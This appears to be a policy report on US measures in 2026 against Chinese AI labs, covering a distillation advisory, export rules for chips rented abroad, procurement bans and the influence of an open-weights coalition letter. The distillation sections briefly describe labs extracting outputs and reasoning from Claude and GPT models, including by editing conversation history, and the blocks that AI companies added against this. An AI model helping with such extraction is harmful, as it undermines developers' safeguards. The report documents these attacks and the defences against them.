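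By 9 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA had published an advisory about six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies believe that DeepSeek has run organized distillation campaigns since late 2024, and that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models from mid-2025 onward to improve Kimi. They also say the widely repeated figure of $5.6 million for training one of DeepSeek's models leaves out the cost of data the company obtained through distillation. The advisory is much more specific than Kratsios's post about Moonshot, but the added detail doesn't prove the accusations.

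After the letter, three security agencies issued a public advisory about Chinese labs, one of four measures that officials had considered and dropped in 2025. The signatories had no strong ground for objecting, because they had accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models was a legitimate concern, and the agencies accused particular companies of "malicious" distillation without condemning the technique. But the advisory could also make a bank's lawyers nervous about running Kimi, even though it forbade nothing. Dean Ball had described this effect in July, and a signatory that depended on Chinese models would have disliked it.

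As of 15 October, the US government had not added any Chinese developer of open-weight models to the Entity List over distillation, and the executive branch had no comprehensive new policy on the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

Washington had at least two legal tools available. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from IAPS, a think tank that favors intervention, discusses the Entity List and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions against foreigners who steal trade secrets. The 2022 law is closer to what the letter's signatories meant by a "targeted" measure, because it depends on a specific unlawful act. But it might be hard to use against distillation, since a lab would have to explain how answers it sells to anyone with an account can be trade secrets. An Entity List designation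 is much broader. IAPS notes that under a rule the Commerce Department had suspended until November 2026, the restrictions would also cover any company at least half owned by a listed one.

In late November, newspapers reported a "distillation crackdown". The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) makes clear that this consisted of technical blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic rather than a new government policy. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which Zhou says had helped distillers extract a model's reasoning. It also separated its models more strictly so that distillers couldn't use an older one to get at a newer one. The signatories had accepted commercial measures of this kind, but the blocks could still inconvenience developers who have innocent reasons to edit a conversation.

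### Chips in overseas data centers

The most important US measure of the period was a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training their models on advanced chips rented abroad. It took effect on 19 November. Earlier export rules had limited the sale of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore.

The rule applies to the chips, not the rental contract. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers chips that a data center already owns if the owner later starts renting them to such customers. Data centers that were already doing so have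 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The Commerce Department separately added license requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across a data center or a linked group of them. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips to run Kimi K3, so a data center could host several copies without a license. For training, 760 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, and K3 probably took more operations than that. The limit therefore allows Chinese labs to run their models overseas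 but makes it very hard to train a competitive new one there.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which cites unnamed sources. The News International reports that chip rules and technical blocks were already delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. One week is very little time for a new rule to delay a model, so the blocks, or data center operators who became cautious in advance, probably caused more of the delay.

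The letter doesn't address chip exports. Its signatories asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, but presumably meant American ones. The rule could leave American developers with fewer good open models to download in 2027, even though they keep the right to download all of them. This would hurt companies that build on Kimi and help Mistral, Reflection and Arcee, whose strongest open-weight competitors would slow down. Nvidia loses some customers. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but the signatories would find it difficult to write a joint comment.

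The measure looks much more like Anthropic's program than the letter's. Anthropic had asked Washington in May to close the gap in the rules on overseas chips. But Anthropic can't take much of the credit either, because the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on this subject, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 (Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*). On 31 May, Commerce also confirmed that it required licenses for advanced chips sent to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

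A scandal may have affected the timing. About a week before Commerce released the rule, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over revelations about his private life, including an affair with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. He returned two weeks later after President Trump said he had done nothing wrong and pushed for his return, according to PBS News' *Why Trump pushed for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026). Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Washington Leaves Door Open for Huang’s Nvidia Return* (2026), found that the affair was speeding up efforts to tighten chip controls. Officials could hardly have written such a detailed rule in a week, but they may have released it sooner because of the scandal, which also left Huang, the letter's most famous supporter, in no position to oppose it.

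The rule also ended an export classification for AI model weights, but this gave developers of open-weight models nothing new. The Biden administration had created the classification in January 2025 for closed weights, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. The Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

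### Procurement, testing and bills in Congress

Zhou lists procurement bans among the ways Washington was restricting Chinese models by October. Such a ban controls what the government buys or lets its staff use, so a private company can ignore it unless it sells to the government. Members of Congress proposed one for Chinese AI in June 2025, in the No Adversarial AI Act. The letter doesn't mention government purchasing.

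Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a more drastic bill even earlier, in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's first big success. It would have banned importing AI technology from China, which critics read as covering downloads. That would be the clearest case of a restriction the signatories opposed, but Congress hadn't passed the bill in the 18 months before the letter.

The administration doesn't seem to have required open-weight models to pass any review before release. The process that cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July applied to a closed model. The signatories had praised "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", but they wanted protections tied to harms that had already occurred, and a test that could block a release would conflict with that.

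| Measure | What happened | The signatories' position |
|---|---|---|
| General restriction on open weights | No such restriction by mid-October | Opposed |
| Compulsory testing of open models before release | No sign of it | Probably opposed |
| Entity List designation over distillation | None by mid-October | Probably opposed as too broad |
| Advisory about six Chinese labs | Published by 9 September | Accepted the concern |
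| Technical blocks on distillation by OpenAI and Anthropic | In place by November | Accepted |
| Limits on government use of Chinese models | In place by October | Not addressed |
| License rule for chips in overseas data centers | In force from 19 November | Not addressed |
| End of the export classification for closed weights | In force from 19 November | Not addressed |

### Whether the letter influenced policy

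Washington took none of the steps the signatories opposed, but it had also declined to take them before the letter. Officials dropped all four of their 2025 plans without the coalition's help. In the week the letter came out, Axios described the administration as wanting to preserve open development while taking a hard line on China. That description would also have fit its policy in November.

The best argument that the letter had some influence is that pressure for restrictions was growing in July. A leading opponent of restrictions had left the White House, K3 had alarmed people, and the Treasury secretary was threatening sanctions. The letter could have helped keep a majority of officials in favor of restraint. But other events could have had the same effect. British and American testers found K3's hacking abilities unimpressive the day before the letter, and nearly 200 startups sent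 the White House their own appeal that same day. Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) had reported in June that diplomacy also gave officials a reason to wait.

The Commerce Department's announcement of the chip rule, BIS (2026), mentions neither the letter nor open weights. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, so the decisions came from offices concerned with security and finance. David Sacks, who advises the White House, commented on who had signed, but he had been defending open models before the letter existed. If the letter had changed somebody's mind, there might be some evidence of it, such as an official mentioning it in testimony or a draft rule dropped in August, though private conversations could have mattered without leaving any trace.

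#### Research on large and varied coalitions

Political scientists have studied whether coalitions get what they want, but mostly coalitions that did more than sign a statement. *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (Nelson and Yackee, 2012) combined a survey of groups that took part in federal rulemaking with an analysis of the rules, and found that coalitions had more influence when they were larger and their members agreed. Those groups were responding to draft rules and could ask an agency to change particular provisions. The letter had 273 signatories, but they had no draft to respond to, and they agreed partly because they had left out the subjects on which they would have disagreed, especially China.

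In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk compared what coalitions wanted with what governments eventually did on 50 policy issues in five European countries. She found that having different kinds of members helped coalitions on issues that received a lot of public attention. On obscure issues it did not help and could even hurt, probably because a varied group is harder to keep together and officials care less about signs of broad support.

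Open weights had public attention in July, so by this finding a diverse coalition should have had an advantage, but the letter's signatories aren't very diverse in Junk's sense. She was interested in coalitions that unite different parts of society, such as businesses and citizens' groups. About 95% of the signatories are businesses, and the few nonprofits mostly develop or promote open technology. Officials would have learned more about public support from the signatures of a labor union, a consumer group and a hospital association than from those of another hundred software companies.

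Both studies also describe patterns across many cases, which can't show what caused the outcome in a single case. The signatories had the advantage of asking Washington to leave its policy unchanged. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington over four years for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that policy did not change on most of them, so people who want the government to leave things alone usually win. The signatories would probably have got their way even if only 25 people, or no one, had signed.
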